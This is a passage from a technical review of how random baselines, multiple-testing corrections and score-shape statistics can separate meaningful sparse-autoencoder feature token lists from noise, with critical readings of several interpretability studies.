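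Choosing the statistic in advance matters because trying several raises the risk of a false positive. With five independent statistics, a meaningless feature has a 23 per cent chance of reaching p < 0.05 on at least one. Each statistic also needs its own baseline. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* does this for dictionaries from different training runs, comparing every similarity score with the same measure computed on random dictionaries.

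The baseline must also have the same structure as the real data. *Prediction is not Explanation* (2025) gives an example from research that predicts the properties of concepts from BERT's vectors. One baseline replaced the table of properties with random numbers. Another gave each concept its original number of properties but chose them at random. Neither table recorded the concepts' real properties, yet the second scored significantly better, so comparing it with the first could wrongly suggest that BERT encodes those random properties.

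If the statistic is a coherence rating from a person or a language model, the judge shouldn't know which list comes from the feature. One can remove the scores and headings, then show the feature's list and the random directions' lists one at a time in random order. The judge should also be able to answer that a list has no theme.

Liu and Deng took some of these precautions. They showed the language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct lists of five tokens and asked whether each list had one coherent meaning, without revealing which features had passed their tests. But all the lists came from real features, so the answers don't show how often the model would find a coherent meaning in a random list.

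A yes-or-no rating also limits how small a p-value can get. Suppose the judge finds 30 of 999 random lists coherent. A feature that also gets a "yes" ties with all 30, so its p-value is 31/1,000, or 0.031, and more draws won't make it much smaller. Testing thousands of features requires a finer scale or a numerical statistic.

### Testing a whole dictionary

The usual threshold of 0.05 is too lenient for a dictionary of 16,384 features. The Bonferroni correction divides it by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/16,384, or about 0.000003. This keeps the chance of any false positive at 5 per cent or less. A feature needs at least 327,679 random draws to reach that threshold, and with exactly that many it must score higher than every random direction.

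That is 20 random directions for every feature in the dictionary. This is feasible for a numerical statistic, especially since the same draws can be reused for every feature, but a judge would have to read more than 300,000 lists.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false positives among the features that pass. Sort the *n* p-values from smallest to largest, and find the largest *k* for which

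p₍ₖ₎ ≤ k × 0.05 / n

where p₍ₖ₎ is the *k*-th smallest. The first *k* features pass. The threshold becomes less strict as more features pass, because a few false positives matter less among thousands of discoveries than among ten.

| Features that pass | Highest p-value allowed | Minimum number of draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000003 | 327,679 |
| 10 | 0.00003 | 32,767 |
| 328 | 0.001 | 999 |
| 3,000 | 0.009 | 109 |

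With 999 null draws, a meaningless feature has a 1 in 1,000 chance of beating them all, so about 16 in a dictionary of 16,384 meaningless features would do so. If 328 features beat all the draws, about 16 of them, or 5 per cent, should be false positives. If only 50 did, 16 would be nearly a third, and we would need more draws to tell which ones to trust.

Some false positives remain. If 3,000 features pass, as many as 150 of them may be meaningless on average, so passing isn't strong evidence that any particular feature near the threshold is meaningful.

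The bottom-token lists offer another way to estimate the number of false positives, without any random draws. It borrows from a statistical method called knockoffs, which compares each variable with an artificial copy. *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014) uses the fact that a variable with no effect is equally likely to score above or below its copy, so the negative scores show how many positive ones to expect by chance. *Panning for Gold* (2016) gives a version with a plus-one correction. Applied to the gap W between a feature's two lists, with *t* as the cut-off, it is

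estimated false share = (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / number with W ≥ t

If 3,000 features have a gap of at least *t* and 149 have a gap of −*t* or lower, the estimate is (149 + 1)/3,000, or 5 per cent. Features that truly suppress a coherent set of tokens add to the second count, which makes the estimate too high and therefore conservative.

Both methods are less reliable when features resemble each other. *A powerful procedure that controls the false discovery rate with directional information* (2025) notes that work on false discovery rates, including Benjamini and Hochberg's, commonly assumes independent tests. *Mirror and knockoff+ thresholds under dependence* (2026) shows that overall symmetry is not enough for the knockoff estimate, because the signs of the meaningless scores can be symmetric as a group and still tend to agree. For example, two nearly identical decoder vectors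 have nearly identical lists, so their gaps will almost always have the same sign. Grouping such features before counting them would reduce the problem. The Benjamini-Hochberg method also has a stricter version that is valid under any dependence. For 16,384 features, this version divides the thresholds by about 10.

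## What have random controls found so far?

Researchers have often compared features with random alternatives, but have rarely compared their token lists. The main exception is a 2022 experiment in which people found more than twice as much to interpret in the lists of real vectors as in those of random vectors. Later studies mostly randomised an autoencoder or a whole network, then scored descriptions of the text that activates its features. In some, the random version scored nearly as well as the real one, and it isn't clear what that implies.

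### People reading lists from random vectors

Geva and colleagues ran the 2022 experiment on the feed-forward layers of two models: the 12-layer version of GPT-2, and WikiLM, which has 16 layers and a vocabulary of 267,744 whole words. Each neuron in these layers adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation, so the vector plays the same role as a feature's decoder vector.

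Researchers sampled ten vectors per layer, 120 from GPT-2 and 160 from WikiLM, and gave the top 30 tokens of each to graduate students in language processing. The students looked for patterns shared by at least four tokens and classified each pattern as semantic (such as mammals) or syntactic (such as past-tense verbs). For WikiLM's vectors, they also used a third class for names. Each vector took 8.5 minutes on average. The comparison group was ten random vectors, drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the real ones.

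| | WikiLM, real | WikiLM, random | GPT-2, real | GPT-2, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens that fit some pattern | 55.1% | 22.7% | 37% | 16% |
| Tokens that fit a semantic pattern | most of the above | 0% | 24.9% | 4% |
| Patterns per vector | 1.5 | about 0.5 | 1.1 | about 0.5 |

The last row is the most useful for interpreting a single list. If random vectors average half a pattern each, up to half of them have at least one. Finding a theme in a list of 30 tokens is therefore weak evidence about that vector, at least when four matching tokens are enough and the theme can be as loose as words that start with *dis-*.

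In GPT-2, nearly all of the difference between real and random vectors came from semantic patterns, which covered 24.9 per cent of the tokens for real vectors and 4 per cent for random ones. Other patterns covered about 12 per cent for both groups (37 minus 24.9 for real vectors and 16 minus 4 for random ones). The random vectors had ten lists of 30 tokens, so 4 per cent is 12 of 300 tokens, or at most three semantic patterns.

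In WikiLM, the students found no semantic or syntactic patterns in the random lists, so the patterns they did find must have been names. This is because names make up a large part of WikiLM's vocabulary. If a fifth of the words were names, 30 words drawn at random would include at least four names 88 per cent of the time.

Ten random vectors is a small sample, but the gap is probably too large to be due to chance. If the share of tokens in a pattern has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across vectors, the average for ten vectors has a standard error of 20/√10, or 6.3 points. The gaps are 21 points in GPT-2 and 32 in WikiLM.

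A bigger worry is that Geva and colleagues don't mention whether the students knew which lists were random. A student who knew might well have stopped searching those lists sooner, and with 8.5 minutes of searching per list, that could easily have affected the results. For WikiLM, the students also saw a short dictionary or Wikipedia description of each word, which would make it easier to notice that several obscure names are, say, villages.

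The same experiment gives a reason not to use the random score as a pass mark. The students also read lists for the full output of a feed-forward layer on real text, which is the sum of what all its neurons add. Excluding stopwords and punctuation, the patterns they found covered 11.8 per cent of the tokens for GPT-2 and 19.7 per cent for WikiLM, slightly less than for random vectors. These outputs are what the layer contributes to the model's prediction, so a vector can matter a great deal and still score below random vectors.

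Geva and colleagues used random vectors in a second check, which tested whether normalising a vector changes its list of top tokens. The lists before and after normalising overlapped by 64.5 per cent on average, compared with roughly zero for a real vector and a random one. The check could hardly have failed, because two unrelated lists of 30 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary share only 0.02 tokens on average, and almost any relationship between two lists would produce more overlap than that.

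### Singular vectors and word embeddings

One can also get token lists from a weight matrix by splitting it into singular vectors and multiplying each of them by the unembedding matrix. The natural control is a matrix of the same shape filled with random normal numbers. Its singular vectors are equally likely to point in any direction, so this is equivalent to a random-direction control.

Researchers who tried this on GPT-2 medium in 2022 found many real singular vectors with lists about a single subject, including one with fire at one end and ice at the other. They saw no semantic structure in the lists from random matrices. This agrees with the GPT-2 result above, but they gave no count of the random lists. They also had GPT-3 label the real lists, and noticed that it tended to assign meanings to lists that had none. They added a second prompt to catch these cases, but reported no labels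 for random matrices, which would have shown how many the second prompt missed.

Readable singular vectors would be limited evidence even with a perfect control, because they may only show that the weights reflect which words occur together. Latent semantic analysis gets readable word lists from the singular vectors of a simple table of how often each word occurs in each document. Also, when two singular values are nearly equal, a little noise in the matrix mixes their vectors and therefore their word lists.

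In *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017) tested something similar to token lists without human readers. They trained 300-dimensional GloVe vectors for 50,000 words and collected 110 categories of words, such as metals and cooking, averaging 91 words each. They then sorted the vocabulary by each dimension and checked whether the words at the top or bottom came from one category.

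For a category of *n* words, a dimension's score is the percentage of those words that appear among its top 5*n* words, or among its bottom 5*n* if that is higher. Each dimension keeps its highest score across all categories. GloVe's dimensions averaged 12.0, more than twice the 5.1 for word vectors made of random numbers. The researchers describe GloVe as close to random, which is fair on their scale, since a space they built from the categories scored 71.3.

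The random score shows how much a reader can gain by choosing the category after seeing the results. For one category of average size, chosen in advance, the top words number 5 × 91 = 455 out of 50,000, so a random dimension should catch about 0.9 per cent of the category. Choosing the best of 110 categories at either end of the dimension raises that to 5.1 per cent. A person reading a token list has far more than 110 themes to choose from.

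The gap between 12.0 and 5.1 doesn't show that GloVe's dimensions are meaningful. Random word vectors have no clusters, so *copper* and *zinc* get unrelated scores. Comparing GloVe with random vectors is therefore the same kind of test as shuffling the labels of a token list, which the previous section showed is too easy to pass. A harder control would keep the trained vectors and draw random directions through them. GloVe's training objective depends on the vectors only through their dot products, so rotating the whole space wouldn't change it. Random directions might therefore score about 12 as well.

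### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Most of the remaining studies measured how well a short description predicts which text activates a feature, and none tested token lists. False positives are a known risk here. In the BERT result from the previous section, annotators found patterns about as often for random directions as for the model's own coordinates.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model itself. They used the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on five versions of each:

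- the normal trained model
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embedding and unembedding matrices left in place
- the model as it was before its first training step
- the trained model with its input scrambled, so that each occurrence of a token gets a fresh random vector

For 100 features sampled from each autoencoder, Llama-3.1-70B wrote a description of each feature from the text that activates it. The model then saw passages with certain tokens highlighted and judged, from the description alone, whether those tokens were the ones that activate the feature. The score is the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms, and guessing gives 0.5.

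In the largest model, scores for the trained and random networks overlapped across the layers. Only the version with scrambled input scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. The results were similar when Heap and colleagues trained the autoencoders on ten times as much text, and when they varied the autoencoders' size and sparsity on one of the smaller models.

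The features themselves differed, though, when Heap and colleagues measured how widely each one's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a greater variety of tokens, while features in the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. A description such as "the word *ice*" is easy to write and check, so a network full of such features scores well.

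### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder but not the language model. Their "frozen decoder" version fixes all the decoder vectors at random values and trains everything else. A looser "soft-frozen" version lets each decoder vector move during training, as long as its cosine with its random starting point stays at 0.8 or more. A third version, the "frozen encoder", fixes the vectors that determine when a feature activates.

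One test sampled 200 features from each autoencoder in the middle of Gemma-2-2B. GPT-4o mini described the text that activates each feature, then used the descriptions to sort 50 activating passages from 50 others. It was right 90 per cent of the time for a fully trained autoencoder and 88 per cent for its soft-frozen counterpart. With a frozen encoder, about 30 per cent of the features still scored above 70 per cent. The test was run only once per autoencoder.

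They also ran three tests that don't involve descriptions. The first is how much of the variation in the activations the autoencoder reproduces. The second is whether a single feature can detect a concept such as the topic of a news story. The third is whether editing features can change one fact and leave others alone, so that the model places Paris in Japan but still has its people speak French. These are the results for one common type of autoencoder, averaged over three training runs:

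| Version | Decoder vectors | Variation reproduced | Concept detection | Fact editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Learned | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Partly random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | Random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | Learned | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues' random baselines come close to fully trained autoencoders, though the paper's summary says they match them. The summary reports 0.69 for the baselines against 0.72 for the trained autoencoders on detection, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. Those two baseline scores come from different rows of the table, and no single random version achieves both. Across all the paper's models and layers, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on reproduction, 21 of 30 on detection and 20 of 30 on editing.

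The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A vector with a cosine of exactly 0.8 to its starting direction *r* can be written as

d = 0.8 r + 0.6 v

where *v* is perpendicular to *r* and training can choose it freely. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so the top token of a purely random direction has a cosine of only about 4.59/√2304, or 0.10, with that direction. If training points *v* at some token's unembedding vector, *d* will have a cosine of about 0.6 with that token, while the random part contributes at most about 0.08 to any token. The learned part would decide the whole top of the list. Even if the vectors had to keep a cosine of 0.95 with their starting points, the learned part could contribute 0.31.

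Korznikov and colleagues argue the opposite. They calculate that the chance that any of their 73,728 starting vectors has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a given true feature is less than 10⁻³¹⁵. The calculation is correct, but a decoder vector doesn't need to be that close to a feature to represent it usefully or to have a sensible token list. Nobody has published the token lists of soft-frozen features, and they might look normal.

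The frozen decoder is the more interesting case for token lists because its decoder vectors are random and never change, so its lists are those of random vectors. For this version, Korznikov and colleagues report results with random vectors matched to the covariance of real activations, which did better than spherical ones. The encoder can still learn to activate each feature on a consistent kind of text, so a feature could have an accurate description and a list of ten meaningless tokens. A high score for descriptions of activating text is therefore not evidence that the feature's token list is meaningful.

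In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues used artificial data so that they could compare the decoder vectors with the true directions. Each activation had 100 dimensions and was the sum of a few of 3,200 known directions, some of which appeared much more often than others. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced 71 per cent of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. If real autoencoders fail in the same way, many token lists belong to directions that the model doesn't use as units. However, the artificial features were independent of one another, and real ones aren't. The researchers present the whole study as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on autoencoders.

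### A dictionary with no training at all

In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) found a much larger difference. Shen aimed to predict how clinical trials will turn out, using autoencoder features that detect medical concepts in the trial's plan. To see whether the autoencoder was necessary, Shen replaced it with a fully untrained random matrix of the same size. A third version used the 4,096 coordinates of the activations directly.

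A language model named each feature that was useful for the predictions. A second model, given only that name, then had to pick out the passages on which the feature was active. The ordinary version of this test used the passages that activated the feature most strongly, and a harder version also included passages that activated it weakly.

| | Autoencoder | Coordinates | Random dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
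| Names that passed the ordinary test | 46% | 25% | 20% |
| Names that passed the harder test | 25% | 7% | 4% |
| Expert-labelled attributes detected, out of 167 | 58 | 5 | 19 |

The figures in every row but the last come from predicting whether a trial would be completed. The last row uses attributes, such as pregnancy or allergy, that experts had marked in the texts of 1,000 trials.

One in five random directions passes the ordinary test, which is a high rate. If the autoencoder's features passed by luck that often, luck could account for 20 of every 46 passes, or 43 per cent. In the harder test, it could account for 4 of every 25, or 16 per cent. Using the passages with the highest activations probably raises the pass rate of random directions, because those passages are extreme in the same way and so tend to resemble each other. Weakly activating passages are a better check of whether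 the description covers the whole feature.

The comparison is narrow because Shen used one autoencoder at one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested names only on passages about who may join a trial. A predictor had also selected the features. Among all 11,082 features that Shen named when building the list of medical concepts, only 16 per cent passed, so 46 per cent is not the pass rate for a typical feature.

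Shen's random dictionary probably did so much worse than Korznikov and colleagues' random versions because less of it was trained. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn a useful pattern of activation from 500 million tokens of text, whereas Shen's dictionary cannot. The models, texts and pass marks also differ, so this explanation would need a direct test.

### Steering with random directions

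In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked at what features make a model write, whereas the other studies so far treat a feature as something that responds to text. They studied how Google's Gemma-3-4B represents its usual assistant character, the characters it plays on request, and the characters in its stories. As a control, they added random vectors, scaled to the strength of real features, to the residual stream and compared the resulting text, but they didn't examine token lists.

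One test used 50 random directions for each of three layers. For every direction, the model wrote 72 short texts, 12 under each of six conditions, with the direction added in some and subtracted in others. A language model judged whether the texts showed a consistent change. To pass, a direction had to have an effect in at least 10 of the 12 texts under at least two conditions.

At layer 9, 72 per cent of random directions passed this test, compared with 60 per cent at layer 17 and 40 per cent at layer 22. So a visible and repeatable effect on the text doesn't show that a direction is meaningful, and may only mean that the push was strong. The researchers then sorted the random directions that passed, and the real features in their study, by type of effect. The table gives percentages for layers 9, 17 and 22 in that order.

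| Effect on the text | Real features | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| More vivid, literary narration | 25, 16, 15 | 0, 3, 0 |
| A particular tone | 5, 21, 18 | 8, 10, 5 |
| A particular subject | 2, 11, 21 | 3, 0, 5 |
| Behaviour typical of the assistant | 7, 2, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| No distinct effect | 26, 26, 21 | 69, 77, 85 |

At layer 9, random directions were slightly more likely than real features to produce a particular tone or subject. In the later layers, real features were much more likely to do so. Most random directions changed the text without producing anything recognisable.

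Danilov and colleagues stress that no random direction made the model behave like the assistant. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because few of the real features did so either: 8 of 108 at layer 9, 5 of 225 at layer 17 and 2 of 196 at layer 22. If random directions produced the effect at the same rates, the chance of seeing none among the 36, 30 and 20 random directions that passed at those layers would be about 6, 51 and 81 per cent. The chance of seeing none at all three layers would be about 3 per cent.

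The researchers also acknowledge that the real features, unlike the random directions, had passed several filters that kept only those active at certain points in conversations and stories. Some of the difference in the table could come from these filters. Real features that failed them would have been a useful third group for comparison.

### Does success on a random network count against features?

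Heap and colleagues' result has appeared under two titles. Korznikov and colleagues cite it as *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, which sounds like an achievement. The later title faults the metrics, and the experiment is consistent with both readings.

The critical reading follows the dead-salmon argument from the first section. If a random network, which has learned nothing, scores the same as a trained one, the score can't show that a feature was learned. This holds no matter why the random network scores well, and it is why Heap and colleagues recommend random networks as a routine baseline.

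But the features in the random networks are repeatable, unlike the salmon's false positives, which would probably have appeared in different spots on a second scan. A feature that responds to *ice* in a random network will also respond to *ice* in new text. This is because every occurrence of the token starts from the same vector, even if that vector is random, and the residual stream carries it through the layers along with whatever they add. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence a different vector, the scores fell to the level of guessing, so the scoring method evidently doesn't rate every feature as meaningful.

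So the description "activates on the word *ice*" can be true in a random network, but it would be a mistake to infer that the model had learned something about ice. Heap and colleagues accept that the autoencoders may be faithfully describing the simple computation by which random networks preserve the structure of their input. They also consider that random layers might add sparse structure of their own. They show with small artificial examples that both explanations are plausible, but leave open which is responsible.

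Language may make it unusually easy for a feature to look meaningful. Most words are rare, and a rare word usually has a fairly specific meaning, so even a feature that only detects one token looks like a concept. In chess, a useful concept such as a knight fork doesn't correspond to one rare symbol. Heap and colleagues point to earlier work in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Bricken and colleagues also found that description scores distinguished trained from random versions of a one-layer language model.

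The real version did better than the random control in Geva and colleagues' lists, in Shen's naming tests and in most of Korznikov and colleagues' comparisons, and the gap tended to widen when the test became more demanding. This is a good reason to think that autoencoders learn something beyond chance. It is weaker evidence about any particular feature, because real features can do better on average even if many of them are meaningless.

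The argument about preserved structure is a weaker defence of token lists. A token list is supposed to describe a feature's effect on the output, but a random network's output isn't meaningful. A coherent list for a feature in such a network might correctly name the token that activates the feature, but it couldn't reflect anything the network had learned to predict.

Heap and colleagues' version with trained embedding and unembedding matrices is the control suggested in the previous section for measuring how often this happens. The only missing step is to multiply those autoencoders' decoder vectors by the unembedding matrix and read the resulting token lists. Pythia has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so a direction that represents *ice* in the input won't necessarily give *ice* a high score in the output.

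## Which statistics separate a meaningful list from noise?

Reading token lists is slow, and readers find themes too easily, so researchers have tried using statistics instead. A statistic can describe the distribution of scores across all tokens, or measure how similar the top tokens are to each other. It still needs a null baseline, because it can also be computed for a meaningless vector.

### The shape of the scores

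Three standard statistics describe the shape: the standard deviation, excess kurtosis and skewness. The first two appeared in earlier sections. For skewness, let *z* be a token's distance from the average score in its list, measured in standard deviations:

skewness = average of z³

Skewness is positive when a few tokens score far above the rest, and negative when a few score far below. Excess kurtosis rises with extreme scores at either end.

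*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) uses the kurtosis, skewness and variance of a neuron's token scores to sort neurons by their effect on the output. Prediction neurons promote a small set of tokens, such as second-person pronouns, so their scores have high kurtosis and positive skewness. Suppression neurons have high kurtosis and negative skewness. One of them makes the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years, less likely. Partition neurons promote a large part of the vocabulary and suppress the rest, so their scores have high variance.

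In the same year, two researchers calculated the same statistics for autoencoder features in layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Most features had roughly normal scores with a few outliers, which were often related words. The others fell into loose groups:

| Group | Shape of the scores | What the features promote or suppress |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction features | Strong positive skewness, medium spread | Promote digits, words in capitals or one form of a verb |
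| Partition features | Wide spread, low kurtosis, often two humps | Separate tokens by capital letter or leading space |
| Suppression features | Negative skewness, low kurtosis | Similar to partition features, but less symmetric |
| Features with very high kurtosis | A few extreme outliers, small spread | Promote closing brackets or quotation marks |

The two researchers also noticed that the suppressed tokens rarely made sense, even when the promoted ones had an obvious theme. One exception was a feature that promoted *Mr* and men's names and suppressed words associated with women. As with *hot* and *cold*, related words are unlikely to appear at opposite ends of a list by chance.

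The general pattern is informal evidence that top-token lists beat chance, since a random vector's two lists should make sense equally often. The researchers gave no counts, but skewness allows a similar comparison without a reader, because reversing a vector reverses the sign of its skewness. If 500 features had a skewness above 1 and 40 had one below −1, chance would account for roughly 40 of the 500. (This assumes that the decoder vectors have no common lean. Real suppression features would make 40 an overestimate.)

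Kurtosis stays the same when the vector is reversed, so this comparison doesn't work for it. It also responds weakly to short lists, because it averages over the whole vocabulary. The table shows examples for GPT-2's 50,257 tokens.

| Token scores | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Normal, except for one token 12 standard deviations up | 0.4 |
| Normal, except for ten tokens 8 standard deviations up | 0.7 |
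| Normal, except for 500 tokens 4 standard deviations up | 1.1 |
| A random direction, if 1 per cent of the token vectors are three times as long as the rest | 1.6 |

A random direction would practically never produce the first three rows if all token vectors had the same length. But the meaningless direction in the last row has the highest kurtosis, so a kurtosis of 1 or 2 means little until we know what kurtosis random directions produce with the same matrix.

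Gurnee and colleagues avoided the length problem by calculating the kurtosis from cosines. The work on autoencoder features used raw scores, so it still has the problem. Neither study compared the kurtosis with that of random directions.

Gurnee and colleagues built a careful random baseline for their main question, whether GPT-2 models trained from different random starts develop the same neurons. For each neuron, they took the highest correlation between its activations and those of any neuron in another model over 100 million tokens, then subtracted the highest correlation with random mixtures of that model's neurons. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons still had a correlation above 0.5 after this subtraction.

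These universal neurons tended to have high kurtosis, but Gurnee and colleagues report it as a percentile among neurons of the same layer. The percentiles show that universal neurons differ from their neighbours, but not how many neurons have higher kurtosis than expected by chance.

The two-humped shape of a partition feature may be stronger evidence than its kurtosis. Suppose tokens with and without a leading space form two equal-sized groups, whose average vectors differ by half the length of a typical token vector. The separation between the groups along a random direction then has a standard deviation of half the spread within each group. Two humps appear only if the separation is more than twice that spread, which happens for about 1 random direction in 16,000. The actual distance between the averages is easy to calculate from the unembedding matrix.

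Without a null baseline, the cutoffs for these classes can be almost arbitrary. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) sets the number of partition neurons at 1,000, then chooses a kurtosis cutoff that separates prediction and suppression neurons from them, which gives an excess kurtosis of about 231. In a vocabulary of 50,000, a list would need one token about 58 standard deviations above the average, or ten tokens about 33 above, to reach that cutoff. No random direction would come close, but many meaningful directions would also fall far short. For example, a list with ten tokens 12 standard deviations above the average has an excess kurtosis of only 3.7.

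Cui and colleagues do compare their vectors, which are columns of a model's weight matrices, with the matched random vectors described earlier. They first estimate how later layers transform each column, then calculate its token scores. Across eight models, the excess kurtosis was on average 2.55 higher for the columns than for the random vectors. The difference ranged from 0.63 in OLMo-2-7B to 5.39 in Granite-3.3-8B.

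This is good evidence that the scores are unusual, but not that the lists are coherent. One neuron in Mistral-7B has *terrain*, *slope* and *landscape* at one end and forms of *grade* at the other, but several other lists that Cui and colleagues print are mostly fragments.

### Testing a set of tokens

A feature may slightly promote thousands of tokens, so its top ten can be a poor summary. Token set enrichment analysis, adapted from a genetics method for a study of GPT-2 small, addresses this problem. It tests whether a set of tokens chosen in advance, such as all numbers, ranks unusually high or low in a feature's sorted scores.

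The test goes down the sorted list, raising a running sum at each token in the set and lowering it at every other token. In a common version, with *m* tokens in the set and *N* in the vocabulary, each increase is 1/*m* and each decrease is 1/(*N* − *m*), so the sum ends at zero. The enrichment score is the furthest the sum gets from zero.

In the toy model from the first section, the order is *cat*, *dog*, *Paris*, *the*, *seven*. For the set *cat* and *dog*, the sum rises to 0.5 and then 1, and the other three tokens bring it back to zero. The score is 1, the highest possible. For the set *cat* and *Paris*, the sum goes 0.5, 0.17, 0.67, 0.33, 0, so the score is 0.67.

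The two researchers built sets of tokens from spelling patterns, parts of speech and common first names, and tested the 5,000 features with the highest skewness. The results were sometimes more informative than the top-token list. For example, one feature's list contained pairs of capital letters after a space, but the feature turned out to promote words in capitals generally, and real text supported this broader description.

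The sets caused some errors. The part-of-speech tagger labelled *Viking*, *Ring* and *String* as verbs ending in *-ing*. One feature scored highly for both past-tense verbs and past participles, largely because the two sets overlap.

The researchers left out p-values, which they thought too rigorous for that stage of the work. They did not estimate the false discovery rate because they lacked time, and they proposed no cutoff for a significant score. This was reasonable for an informal exploration, but the scores can only rank features as a result.

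Even ranking is difficult across sets of different sizes. If the tokens' scores were independent, 5 per cent of meaningless features would score above 0.034 for the set of 1,691 numbers and above 0.093 for the set of 216 past-tense verbs.

A larger problem is that tokens in a natural set have similar vectors, so their scores are not independent. Suppose the scores of number tokens have a pairwise correlation of only 0.1, after removing what they share with the rest of the vocabulary. A random direction then typically shifts the whole set by √0.1, or about 0.32, standard deviations, which gives an enrichment score of about 0.13. About four in five random directions would pass the cutoff of 0.034.

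This is the same error as the gene-category false positives described earlier. The researchers noticed that some sets scored higher than others across many features, and they doubted that set size was the reason. The error may explain this pattern, because sets with tightly clustered vectors would produce it even if the features were random.

The remedy is to run the test on random directions and use a separate cutoff for each set. Testing 5,000 features against five sets takes 25,000 tests, so the results would also need one of the multiple-testing corrections described earlier.

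### Spelling, similarity and entropy

Liu and Deng score the coherence of a list without choosing any sets in advance. They started with 23 statistics and kept three that were only moderately correlated:

- Spelling similarity compares each pair among the top ten tokens. It is 1 minus the number of single-letter edits that turn one token into the other, divided by the length of the longer token. The score is the average over all 45 pairs.
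- Embedding similarity is the average cosine between the vectors of the same pairs.
- Entropy measures how evenly the top 100 scores are spread. A softmax turns them into probabilities p₁ to p₁₀₀, and the entropy is −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p₁₀₀ ln p₁₀₀). It is 0 if one token has all the probability and ln 100, or 4.61, if all 100 tokens are equal.

Turning *freezer* into *frozen* takes three edits, so their spelling similarity is 1 − 3/7, or 0.57. *Ice* and *cold* have a spelling similarity of 0, although their meanings are close. The test therefore favours features that promote variants of one word over features that promote different words for one idea.

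A feature counts as semantic if it passes all three cutoffs. For Gemma-2-9B, these are a spelling similarity above 0.195, an embedding similarity above 0.332 and an entropy below 0.550. The freezer feature from the first section passes with 0.315, 0.424 and 0.084.

| Model | Average pass rate | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.0% | High in the first and last layers, lower in between |
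| Gemma-2-9B | 25.6% | The same |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8% | Near zero in early layers, over 50% in the last |

Each cutoff is the calibration layer's median for that score, so half of that layer's features pass each test by definition. If the three scores were independent, 12.5 per cent of the layer's features would pass all three. These tests therefore don't show that about a quarter of the features have meaningful lists.

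The scores are in fact correlated, which raises that figure. For three normal scores with correlation ρ between each pair, the share above all three medians is

1/8 + 3 arcsin(ρ) / 4π

Liu and Deng report average correlations between 0.53 and 0.69 in absolute value for Gemma-2-9B. With these correlations, the formula gives a pass rate of 26 to 31 per cent for the calibration layer, whatever the features mean. The choice of cutoff therefore largely determines the overall pass rate. When Liu and Deng moved all three cutoffs from the median to the loosest quarter, the average pass rate in Gemma-2-9B rose to 50.5 per cent, and when they used the strictest quarter, it fell to 10.0 per cent.

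The pattern across layers, which they mainly wanted to measure, was much more stable. For the decoder vectors, the ranking of layers by pass rate correlated with the original ranking at 0.95 or higher at every setting they tried.

Liu and Deng don't report a random-direction control, although it would be simple to add. A random direction's list depends only on the unembedding matrix, so the null baseline's pass rate is the same at every layer.

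The early layers of Llama-3.1-8B offer a hint about whether the cutoffs separate meaningful lists from noise. These layers represent information in a form that fits the unembedding matrix poorly, so their decoder vectors may behave much like random directions, and almost none of them pass the cutoffs. If they do behave like random directions, the cutoffs reject most random lists, and few of the passes in Llama's later layers are due to chance. The Gemma models don't offer a similar hint because they use the same matrix for input and output, which may align even their early features with the vocabulary.

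### What the similarity scores measure

Embedding similarity partly repeats information that is already in the token scores. If a decoder vector has a cosine of at least *c* with each of *k* tokens, the average cosine between pairs of those tokens must be at least

(k c² − 1) / (k − 1)

With ten tokens and *c* = 0.6, this is 0.29, about the same as the cutoff for Gemma-2-2B. A vector that points strongly at ten tokens can therefore pass the similarity test automatically. Passing the test is evidence that the direction is unusual, but not separate evidence that the tokens share a meaning.

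Embedding similarity also depends on the average cosine across the whole vocabulary. In GPT-2 that average is 0.27, so ten tokens picked at random would score about 0.27. The cutoff is 0.332 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.092 for Llama-3.1-8B, and the gap may mostly reflect how much all the token vectors in each model have in common. Subtracting each model's average token vector first would make the scores easier to compare across models.

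Entropy has a different weakness, which is clearest in Liu and Deng's second analysis, where they multiplied each feature's encoder vector by the input embeddings to find the tokens that activate it. The entropy cutoff for Gemma-2-9B in this analysis is 4.60496 and the maximum is 4.60517, so at least half the features have almost equal probabilities for all 100 tokens.

When scores are this close together, the entropy is approximately

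ln 100 − variance/2

where the variance is that of the 100 scores. Doubling the length of the encoder vector quadruples the variance, so a longer vector passes more easily even though its list is identical. The decoder scores don't have this problem, because Liu and Deng normalise each decoder vector first.

### How much the judge's agreement shows

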